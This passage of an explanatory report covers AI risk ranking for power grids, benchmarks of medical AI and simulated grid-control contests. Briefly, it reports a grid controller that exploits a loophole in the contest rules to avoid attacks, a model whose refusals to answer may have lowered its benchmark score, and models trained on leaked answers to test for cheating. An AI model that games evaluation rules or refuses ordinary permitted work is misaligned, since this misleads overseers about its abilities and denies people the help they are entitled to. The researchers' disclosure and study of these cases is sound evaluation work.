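| Uses privacy-sensitive data | No | 3 | +0.6 |
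| Is a black box, which experts cannot readily interpret | No | 4 | +0.8 |
| Updates itself after release | No | 3 | +0.6 |
| Works automatically | Yes | 2 | −0.4 |
| Could cause harm beyond the local area | Yes | 2 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **+2.0** |

With equal weights, the net flow is 2.0 ÷ 7 = +0.2857. The paper has −0.2857, which is a sign error. The net flows of all six systems must add up to zero, because whenever one system gains from a comparison, another loses the same amount. They add up to zero with +0.2857 but not with −0.2857.

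The correction moves the forecasting tool to second place. Heymann and colleagues rank it third in their text, behind the tool for connection requests, although the printed figure would put it fifth.

| Rank | System | Number of "yes" answers | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explaining power shortages | 1 | +0.4571 |
| 2 | Forecasting demand | 2 | +0.2857 |
| 3 | Handling connection requests | 3 | +0.1143 |
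| 4= | Checking grid stability | 5 | −0.2286 |
| 4= | Estimating electricity savings | 5 | −0.2286 |
| 6 | Controlling the grid automatically | 6 | −0.4000 |

The ranking simply follows the number of "yes" answers. On any criterion, the gap between a "no" and a "yes" is always 6/5 of a point, however many systems have each answer. The formula for six systems therefore reduces to:

φ(a) = C − 1.2 × (total weight of the criteria on which *a* has a "yes")

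Here C is the same for all six systems, so PROMETHEE II with yes/no answers ranks them in the same order as a weighted count, which requires no pairwise comparisons.

Heymann and colleagues chose the method partly to prevent a good result on one criterion from fully making up for a bad result on another, but a weighted count allows this. The stability checker could cause widespread harm but does not use private data, while the reverse is true of the savings estimator. The two tie because equal weights make a threat to privacy count as much as a threat to the regional grid.

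Even yes/no answers can depend on judgement. Under the paper's rules, a system counts as automatic if it starts or carries out operational actions without human approval. The paper gives the forecasting tool a "yes" because other studies might use its output automatically, and the savings estimator a "yes" because nobody oversees its estimates. Neither tool operates equipment. If both answers were "no", the forecasting tool would tie for first place and the savings estimator would no longer tie with the stability checker.

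### Weights from six experts

Heymann and colleagues asked six people from the energy industry and energy policy to weight the criteria, because they might not be equally important. Each person sorted cards, one for each criterion, from least to most important and put blank cards between them to mark larger gaps in importance. They also stated how many times more important the top criterion was than the bottom one.

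One expert, a research director at a large company, ranked seven criteria on five levels, with self-updating at the bottom and widespread harm at the top, and considered widespread harm three times as important as self-updating. A blank card between the third and fourth levels doubles the gap between them, so there are five equal steps from 1 to 3, each worth 0.4. The levels therefore have the values 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 3. Each criterion's weight is its value divided by 14.2, the total for all seven, which gives 0.07 for self-updating and 0.21 for widespread harm.

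Five of the six experts gave widespread harm the highest weight, between 0.21 and 0.29, compared with 0.14 under equal weighting. The sixth put self-updating and automation first. Weights for the other criteria varied widely, with data from human observation or reports ranging from 0.02 to 0.23. The panel was small, and four of its members had only about one to three years' experience in their roles.

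To test the ranking, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. They drew each weight from the range between its lowest and highest values, including the equal weight. Automatic grid control came last in every run, and the program that explains power shortages came first in almost all of them. The forecasting tool and the tool for connection requests often swapped second and third places. The stability checker usually ranked as riskier than the savings estimator.

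The result for automatic control was certain before the simulation began. Automatic control has a "yes" on every criterion where the forecasting tool, the shortage program, the stability checker or the savings estimator has one, and on at least one more, so no set of positive weights could make it look safer than any of them. Only the tool for connection requests has a "yes" that automatic control lacks, and that criterion never weighs enough within the simulated ranges to change the order. The simulation confirms that the arithmetic is stable, but it is not independent evidence that automatic control is dangerous.

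First place is less certain than the simulation suggests. The tool for connection requests ranks first under the weights of two of the six experts. One of them gave a weight of 0.29 to widespread harm, the only criterion on which the shortage program got a "yes", and a combined weight of 0.26 to the three criteria on which the connection tool did. This order was rare in the simulation because the researchers drew each weight separately, which mostly produces combinations of opinions that no expert held.

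### EPRI's planned framework

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation for the power industry, is trying to create a method that companies can share. EPRI (2026) announced the project, SAFERai.power, on 6 August and promised a risk framework with tiers for different uses, templates for recording evidence, and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World listed 28 founding members, including large utilities, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft, Nvidia, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

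The plans on EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page address some weaknesses of a fixed catalogue. An assessment would cover how independently the AI acts, which systems it can reach and whether it has permission to change them. The lowest level of autonomy is giving advice, so the framework could distinguish a language model that makes recommendations from one that operates switches. Suppliers and utilities would provide separate evidence, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. The NHS divides responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals in a similar way.

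EPRI has published the plan but not the framework, so outsiders cannot yet check how it would score AI uses. Version 1.0 is due in months 13 to 18 of the project, and the full toolkit in 2028. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and each contributes about 80 hours of expert time. Some members sell the technology that the framework will assess. EPRI says that paying more does not give a member more influence, but outsiders will be able to judge that better from the published criteria than from the fee structure.

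### Adding probabilities

Neither Cognito's total nor the PROMETHEE II ranking includes the probability of a failure. Nuclear engineers have long estimated it with probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* applied to whole power plants in 1975. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then work out which safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. For each sequence:

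accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × probability that each safeguard in turn fails

A hypothetical grid enters a dangerous state twice a year. Its AI stability checker misses 1 in 100 of these states, operators overlook 1 in 10 of those the checker misses, and automatic protection fails to contain 1 in 20 of those the operators also overlook. The expected frequency of a blackout from this cause is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

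Now suppose that the operators have come to rely on the checker and overlook 8 in 10 of the states it misses. Blackouts become eight times as frequent, even though the software is as accurate as before. A utility can use calculations like this to compare the benefits of a better model, better training and better protection. It can also multiply frequency by damage to compare rare disasters with common nuisances, which is difficult with ranks.

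AI uses are difficult to score because their failure rates are hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have run for years, but suppliers may update an AI model too often for it to build up such a record. AI errors are also less random than failures from mechanical wear. A model may fail every time it meets a certain combination of weather and power flows, so its failure rate depends on how often that combination occurs, which may shift as the grid changes. A second copy of the model would add little protection because it would tend to fail in the same conditions.

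Testing can supply some of the missing figures, but rare events limit what it can show. A utility would need to see the imaginary checker catch about 300 dangerous states in a row to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1 in 100. At two a year, this would take 150 years. Simulation can produce 300 much faster, but the result applies to the real grid only if the simulated states resemble the real ones. Stewart and colleagues note that there is no standard way to test whether AI is safe for the grid under all scenarios.

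A utility that has no failure rate for the AI can still calculate how often blackouts would occur if the tool always failed. In the first version of the example, the frequency rises to 2 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or once a century. If the utility could tolerate that, it would not need to prove that the model is accurate. It would still need good estimates of how often its operators and protection equipment fail, and the estimate for operators would have to reflect how they behave once they are used to the AI.

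### Ranks and acceptable risk

A utility cannot tell from a ranking whether any of its systems is safe enough. The net flows in PROMETHEE II always add up to zero, whether the systems on the list are all harmless or all dangerous. A system's net flow can also change when the system itself has not. If Heymann and colleagues had left automatic grid control, a more dangerous system, off their list, the net flow of the stability checker would have fallen from −0.2286 to −0.3214. A regulator with a cut-off of −0.3 would then have treated the checker as high-risk.

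Heymann and colleagues deliberately set no cut-offs and present their method as a way to find the most critical systems. They suggest that future versions could compare each system with a risk-free ideal, so that its score would not depend on the other systems on the list. A fixed rule would also remove this dependence. For example, they roughly equate the high-risk class in the EU's AI Act with a "yes" on real-time data, automation and widespread harm. That rule would cover the stability checker and automatic control.

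Such a rule can identify the systems that need the strongest evidence, but that evidence has to come from other sources. A stability checker that misses one dangerous state in 10,000 would have the same answers to all seven questions as one that misses one in three.

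## Benchmark and simulated-patient tests of medical AI

The cheapest way to measure how often a medical AI system makes mistakes is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, including emergencies that a single clinic rarely sees, without involving a patient.

Early medical benchmarks used multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, on which leading models now get nearly perfect scores. Many newer ones use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient followed by a question about what to do. Others simulate a conversation, with a second model playing the patient.

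### Marking an open answer

Unlike an answer to a multiple-choice question, advice about a patient can be partly right, so markers grade it using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 scenarios and 48,000 marking points, or about ten per scenario, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4.1, does the marking. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

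The points cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions. The final percentage combines all five, so a reader cannot tell whether a model lost marks for clumsy wording or for failing to send someone to hospital.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence* reports that models improved quickly on HealthBench Hard, from 0% for GPT-4o to about 40%. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

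OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores are corrected for length, because a long answer can gain marks simply by mentioning more things.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, lower than the older Fable 5. OpenAI ran the Claude tests itself and used a reply from another model, Claude Opus 5, when Fable 5.1 refused to answer, so refusals may partly explain the lower score.

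### Weighting errors by harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, designed a benchmark to measure harm directly. They selected 100 cases across ten specialties from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

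| Rating | What counts as an error | Possible harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Nothing, because the benefit is uncertain | None counted | ⅓ |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

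An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way. Otherwise it dropped to moderate.

A language model compares each answer with the list of actions and gives half credit for a partial match, such as the right drug at a different dose. Three formulas then produce the score:

precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all the listed actions recommended

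recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all the appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has six appropriate actions. Omitting one could cause severe harm, omitting another could cause moderate harm, and the other four are minor. Their total weight is 24 + 8 + 4 = 36. Neither answer below recommends anything harmful, so both have 100% precision.

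| Answer | Actions included | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits only the most important action | 5 of 6 (83%) | 12 ÷ 36 = 33% | 50% |
| Omits three minor actions | 3 of 6 (50%) | 33 ÷ 36 = 92% | 96% |

A simple count would favour the more dangerous answer. Weighting corrects this within a case, but an average over many cases can still hide severe errors. A model that scores 95% on 97 cases and zero on three averages about 92%, the same as a model that scores 92% on every case. Wu and colleagues therefore also reported the share of cases with a potentially severe error.

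That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omissions are hard for a doctor to catch because an incomplete list of recommendations looks much like a complete one.

The high share of omissions partly reflects strict marking. The marker often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages are not rates of injury in real care.

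The four clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, made the fewest severe errors. The researchers found no statistically significant differences among the four, so a hospital choosing between them has little reason to rely on their order. Companies still advertised their rank. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) promoted Doximity's tool, and AMBOSS also advertised first place in NOHARM.

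### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on OpenAI's health service for consumers in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood results and one with only symptoms and history. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

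- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer. This produced 960 answers, half for cases with a single correct letter and half for cases where two neighbouring letters were acceptable.

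The most widely quoted result, that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 answers about only two conditions. It underrated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about four other, classic emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

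ChatGPT Health underrated urgency in 9% of the 480 answers with a single correct letter. The study therefore gives a failure rate of 9%, 52% or 0%, depending on which cases one counts. None of these figures is the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss among its actual users, because the researchers did not choose conditions in proportion to how common they are.

ChatGPT Health also often overstated urgency. When the patient could safely stay at home, 65% of its answers were too urgent. This rose to 95% for the versions without measurements. Such advice rarely injures the patient, but it could fill clinics with people who do not need to be there.

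Extra information could make ChatGPT Health less safe. In a scenario about a person who was considering suicide and had identified a method, it displayed a crisis message in all 16 runs without laboratory results and vital signs, but in none of the runs where the researchers added them.

A user cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases where they underrated an emergency.

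Triage results for one product do not carry over to another. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended to be cautious.

### How the format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such instructions matter. They gave the 60 original vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats. The formats used either the original wording or a patient's everyday language, and required either a letter or a free answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also marked the free answers, each converting them to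 letters.

| Wording | Form of answer | Correct or acceptable, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the share of underrated emergencies tripled. The emergency figures come from only four vignettes, so they have little effect on overall accuracy.

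When the models answered patients' messages in free text, the markers gave a C to every emergency the models underrated, instead of a D, the emergency rating. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check. The markers scored this as C because they had to score the main recommendation. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D every time.

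Free answers can score better than letter answers. In a separate asthma case, which language models wrote under a physician's direction, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but in none of 25 letter answers. A benchmark with only one format could therefore make the same model look safe or dangerous, depending on which format it used.

The format does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, however. For the asthma attack with measurements, it chose a less urgent letter in 13 of 16 answers, while the six models in the replication chose D in all 12 runs with the same form of prompt. ChatGPT Health seems to have been worse at this case than they were.

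Medical opinion differs on whether its answer was dangerous. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the patient's carbon dioxide level, low oxygen and weak breathing test pointed to impending respiratory failure. The physician who checked the replication disagreed that either version of the asthma case had to be an emergency. Without those two vignettes, the original study's emergency figure would include only ketoacidosis, with 5 errors in 32 answers.

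### The same models with and without people

In all of these tests, researchers chose what to tell the model, but a patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. Participants chose one of five actions, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the controls, searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

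When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

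| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Average number of relevant conditions in participants' answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| None (controls) | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Some participants never gave the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16 of them. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

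The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers contained one. A typical conversation included about two possible conditions. Only a third of the conditions mentioned were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

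The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right action in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult, and did not predict this at all for naming conditions.

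The study took place in 2024, so its results may not apply to today's much better models, which may ask more useful questions and explain their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues say newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether their users will benefit.

A trial with doctors suggests that the gap has not disappeared. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians cases from NOHARM, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, unlike the models in Bean's study, but many AI systems alone still scored higher than physicians using it. The physicians lost marks by leaving out many of its good suggestions, which is a separate danger from relying on AI too much. Plans that combined their own ideas with all of its recommendations would have scored higher than either alone.

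### Leaked questions, tidy cases and disagreeing experts

A model can score well on questions that were in its training data without being able to answer new ones. HealthBench is open source, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* noted, so a developer could train a model on it by accident or on purpose. Test designers usually guard against this by keeping some questions secret. Wu and colleagues, for example, published 30% of their cases and withheld the rest.

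The researchers also tested how cheating would affect scores. They gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the secret ones. None of the systems in the main study showed this pattern. The check can detect memorised answers, but it would not detect a model tuned to the general style of the test, since that would raise scores on both sets of cases.

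Another objection is that test cases are too tidy. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that many impressive results come from narrow tests without the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. The triage vignettes, for example, give exact symptom durations and the number of doses a patient took from an inhaler, a level of detail that few worried patients include when they write.

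NOHARM partly answers this objection by using real questions from doctors. Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on the variants. The cases are still tidier than ordinary practice, because the researchers picked ones with enough detail, and specialists added missing facts or adjusted the recommended care in 61% of them.

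Experts may also disagree about the right answer. In NOHARM, the three doctors' ratings fell within three neighbouring points on the scale for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. The automatic marker agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Using a marker from another company made little difference.

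This shows that the marker applies the rubric much as a doctor would, but the rubric itself could still be wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 disputed answers from the triage replication. The physician chose an urgency level within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of them. The researchers had picked difficult answers, so the disagreement would be smaller in a random sample, but emergency scores can depend heavily on a few difficult cases. A benchmark should therefore report which cases its experts disputed and how the results change when those cases are excluded.

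### From a test score to patients

A poor score is often more informative than a good one. If a model is given all the facts, in several formats, and still misses what experts agree is an emergency, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a frightened patient who leaves many of those facts out. A hospital can reject such a model without putting anyone at risk. It can also rerun the test after a supplier's update and investigate any drop in the score.

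A good score shows that a model can give suitable advice when it receives this kind of information in this form, but it is much weaker evidence of what patients will do. In Bean's study, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, while their users did so at most 34.5% of the time. If a model that was always right when tested alone lost information at the same rate, its users would name a relevant condition at most about 36% of the time (34.5 ÷ 0.949). A developer of such a chatbot would therefore gain far more by improving the conversation than by adding medical knowledge.

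Even a perfect score could not rule out rare errors. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but these are 11 versions each of 100 cases, and a model that fails one version will often fail the others. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula in which *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation between results for the same case:

effective number of independent cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

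Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85, which makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent cases. A model with no severe errors in that many cases could still make a severe error in one of every 40 to 60 similar consultations, at 95% confidence. The cases also came from outpatient care and were mostly not urgent, so the result would be weak evidence of how safe the model is in an emergency department.

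Better laboratory tests could narrow this gap. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions and every model gets the same answers. This would test whether a model asks for the right facts, but not whether a real person would understand its advice. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a varied group of real users before release. Their participants were not ill, frightened or in pain, so measuring the effect on patients' health would still require trials in clinics.

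## Tests on simulated grids and control-room tasks

Power grids are easier to simulate than patients' responses to a chatbot, because physical laws determine the load on every line once engineers know the layout of the lines, the output of each power plant and the demand from customers. A developer can therefore let an AI system make thousands of mistakes in a simulator and calculate the consequences of each one. On a real grid, a single mistake could black out a city, so tests normally start in simulation.

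### Relieving one overloaded line

Suppose a wind farm sends 220 megawatts (MW) to a city over three parallel lines. Line 1 has half the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of each of the others, so it carries 110 MW while lines 2 and 3 carry 55 MW each. Line 1 can safely carry only 100 MW, and the others 120 MW each. An agent, here meaning any program that chooses actions, has to reduce the load on line 1. It can switch lines off, or replace some of the wind power with power from a gas plant in the city.

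For each option, the simulator recalculates the flows and then removes each remaining line in turn to check the N-1 criterion. When a line fails, its power moves to the others:

new flow = old flow + L × flow on the failed line

L is the share of the failed line's power that another line picks up. If line 2 fails, two-thirds of its power moves to line 1 and one-third to line 3. After the agent replaces 20 MW of wind power, line 1 carries 100 MW and line 2 carries 50 MW. Losing line 2 would raise the flow on line 1 to 100 + ⅔ × 50 ≈ 133 MW.

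| Action | Flow afterwards | Worst single failure | N-1 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off line 1 | 110 MW each on lines 2 and 3 | 220 MW on a line with a limit of 120 MW | Fails |
| Replace 20 MW of wind power | 100 MW on line 1, 50 MW on each of the others | 133 MW on line 1, which has a limit of 100 MW | Fails |
| Replace 70 MW of wind power | 75 MW on line 1, 37.5 MW on each of the others | 100 MW on line 1, exactly its limit | Passes |

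All three actions remove the overload. Switching off line 1 burns no extra gas, but it is the most dangerous of the three because if another line then failed, the remaining line would soon overload and disconnect too, cutting the city off from the wind farm. A tester who checked only whether the overload had gone might still prefer this action.

The formula ignores voltage and energy losses, but it is fast enough to shortlist actions, which engineers can then check with a slower, more exact calculation.

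### Learning to Run a Power Network

Automatic control of the grid's layout ranked as the riskiest of the six uses compared earlier. The best-known tests of it are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE runs with partners. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which attracted more than 300 participants.

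Each agent ran a simulated network for a week, in 2,016 steps of five minutes. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, change the output of power plants, and simulate an action before taking it. An overloaded line disconnected if the agent did not relieve it in time, and the run ended as soon as any customers lost power.

The contest had two tracks. In one, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy differed from the shares in the training data. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that took no action scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs, and no agent earned them.

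A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06 over 24 test weeks. In the track with the opponent, all agents failed the same nine of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. Marot and colleagues later judged two of the nine to be nearly impossible to complete with the actions available. A blackout in the simulator is therefore not always the agent's fault, and testers need to know roughly what the best achievable score is before they can interpret a result.

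The winning agent's most impressive performance came in one December week, when the opponent disconnected a major line at 6 a.m., just as demand was rising. Over the next four hours the agent took 20 actions, some in sequences of three to five that human operators would struggle to work out. It was the only agent to survive this attack, but it then failed after another that, according to the organisers, a human could most probably have handled. They concluded that such an agent was better suited to assisting an operator than to running a grid alone.

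The contest also showed how badly an agent can perform in conditions it was not trained on. An agent from an earlier contest, which had no opponent, scored 58 under that contest's rules but 19 when the opponent was added. The 2020 winner, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71 without it and 61 with it.

In the next contest, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), agents also earned points for alerting a human at the right time. The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 test scenarios. Each failed in the other eight, and seven of those were the same for both agents. If their failures had been independent, only about three would have overlapped. Blackouts may have been impossible to avoid in some scenarios, but either agent would have been a poor backup for the other.

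### The 2026 contest and European operator assistants

The results have improved. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of 208 final test weeks in a 2026 contest, on a network with 118 substations and 186 lines. The controller generates possible actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best, without using a learned decision rule. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. Versions in which machine learning proposed or ranked actions did no better, so a grid operator should compare an AI controller with a good conventional one, not only with doing nothing.

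Part of the success came from a loophole in the contest's rules. The opponent could not attack a region while any of its 22 target lines in that region was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one target line switched off in each of the three regions unless the network was too heavily loaded. Over 764 practice weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62.

Having one line already off would not protect a region from a storm, and it would leave the grid with less spare capacity to withstand the storm. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclosed the trick and measured its effect. The controller completed 706 practice weeks with it and 679 (89%) without it. The lower figure is better evidence of how well the controller copes with failures, because the controller faced far more of them without the trick.

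Other researchers are trying to make the tests more realistic. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a set of tasks designed with major grid operators. It uses the same simulation software as the competitions, but its designers say that simulators must become more realistic before the methods are ready for use. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides control among several agents, because several organisations often share control of a real grid.

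The 2026 contest is part of AI4REALNET, a European project that develops AI assistants for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators. Some of its programs simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks so that testers can measure how well a system recovers. The tests also include human users, and the researchers plan to measure their workload and trust.

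The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, is now open source, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. One of its two test cases covers the move from simulation to a real grid, where the assistant must alert the operator if its data are too limited to act alone.

Other European assistants have little authority. GridCompanion, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, helps control room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, according to VDE (2026). GridOptions leaves every decision to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy".

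### Many AI users on one grid

A test of one agent cannot show what happens when many companies on the same grid use AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied this at RAND, an American research organisation. They adapted an existing model with two types of company. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much their customers will use. The model measures the performance of the whole grid as:

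performance = benefits of using power − cost of generating it − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

The penalty λ is large, so a mismatch quickly outweighs any savings. At each step, the model picks one company at random to revise its decision. The company chooses option *a* with probability:

Pr(*a*) = exp(T × *u*(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(T × *u*(*b*))

Here *u* is the company's payoff, and the sum is over all options *b* it considers. A higher T makes the company more likely to choose the best option, but every option has some chance of being chosen. If T × *u* is 5 lower for one option than for another, the company chooses it about 1/148 as often.

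The researchers gave some companies one of four AI abilities: considering more options, deciding more often, losing their connection less often, or choosing the best option more reliably. Only the ability to consider more options caused the problem. Companies with this ability considered every option, while other companies considered only small changes to their current decision. The researchers ran the model 50 times at each level of AI use, with 1,000 steps per run.

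| AI users of each type | Performance of the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rose slowly towards the maximum |
| 3 | Rose faster and stayed fairly stable |
| 6, 10 or 12 | Rose fastest, but more runs then fell towards a much worse level |

The maximum was near 0 and the worse level was about −4.5 million. With one AI user of each type, the average final value was about −15,000. These figures are useful only for comparison because they don't correspond to money or hours of lost power.

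Tapia and colleagues explain the drop by the size of the mistakes. A company that considers only small changes makes only small mistakes, which the next company can easily offset. A company using AI occasionally makes a very large change that turns out badly. The next company may be unable to correct it, either because it can make only small changes or because it is the wrong type of company. It may also make a mistake of its own. Companies without AI therefore act as a buffer, which shrinks as more companies adopt AI.

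RAND gave general readers a slightly different explanation, saying that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves. However, the model does not represent understanding, and operators without AI differ in it only by having fewer options.

The hazard may not be specific to AI. When the researchers ran the original model, in which every company could consider every option, many runs also fell to the worse level and none of those recovered. The cause seems to be many companies making large changes without coordination, which could also happen with ordinary software. The model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it does not predict blackouts. The researchers acknowledge that a better decision method might make fewer bad choices.

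Even so, the result shows how a small test could miss this hazard. A regulator who tried the AI with one company of each type would have seen the grid improve and might have approved it for everyone. RAND recommends sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can test AI before using it on the grid. A sandbox would have to simulate many users at once to find this hazard.

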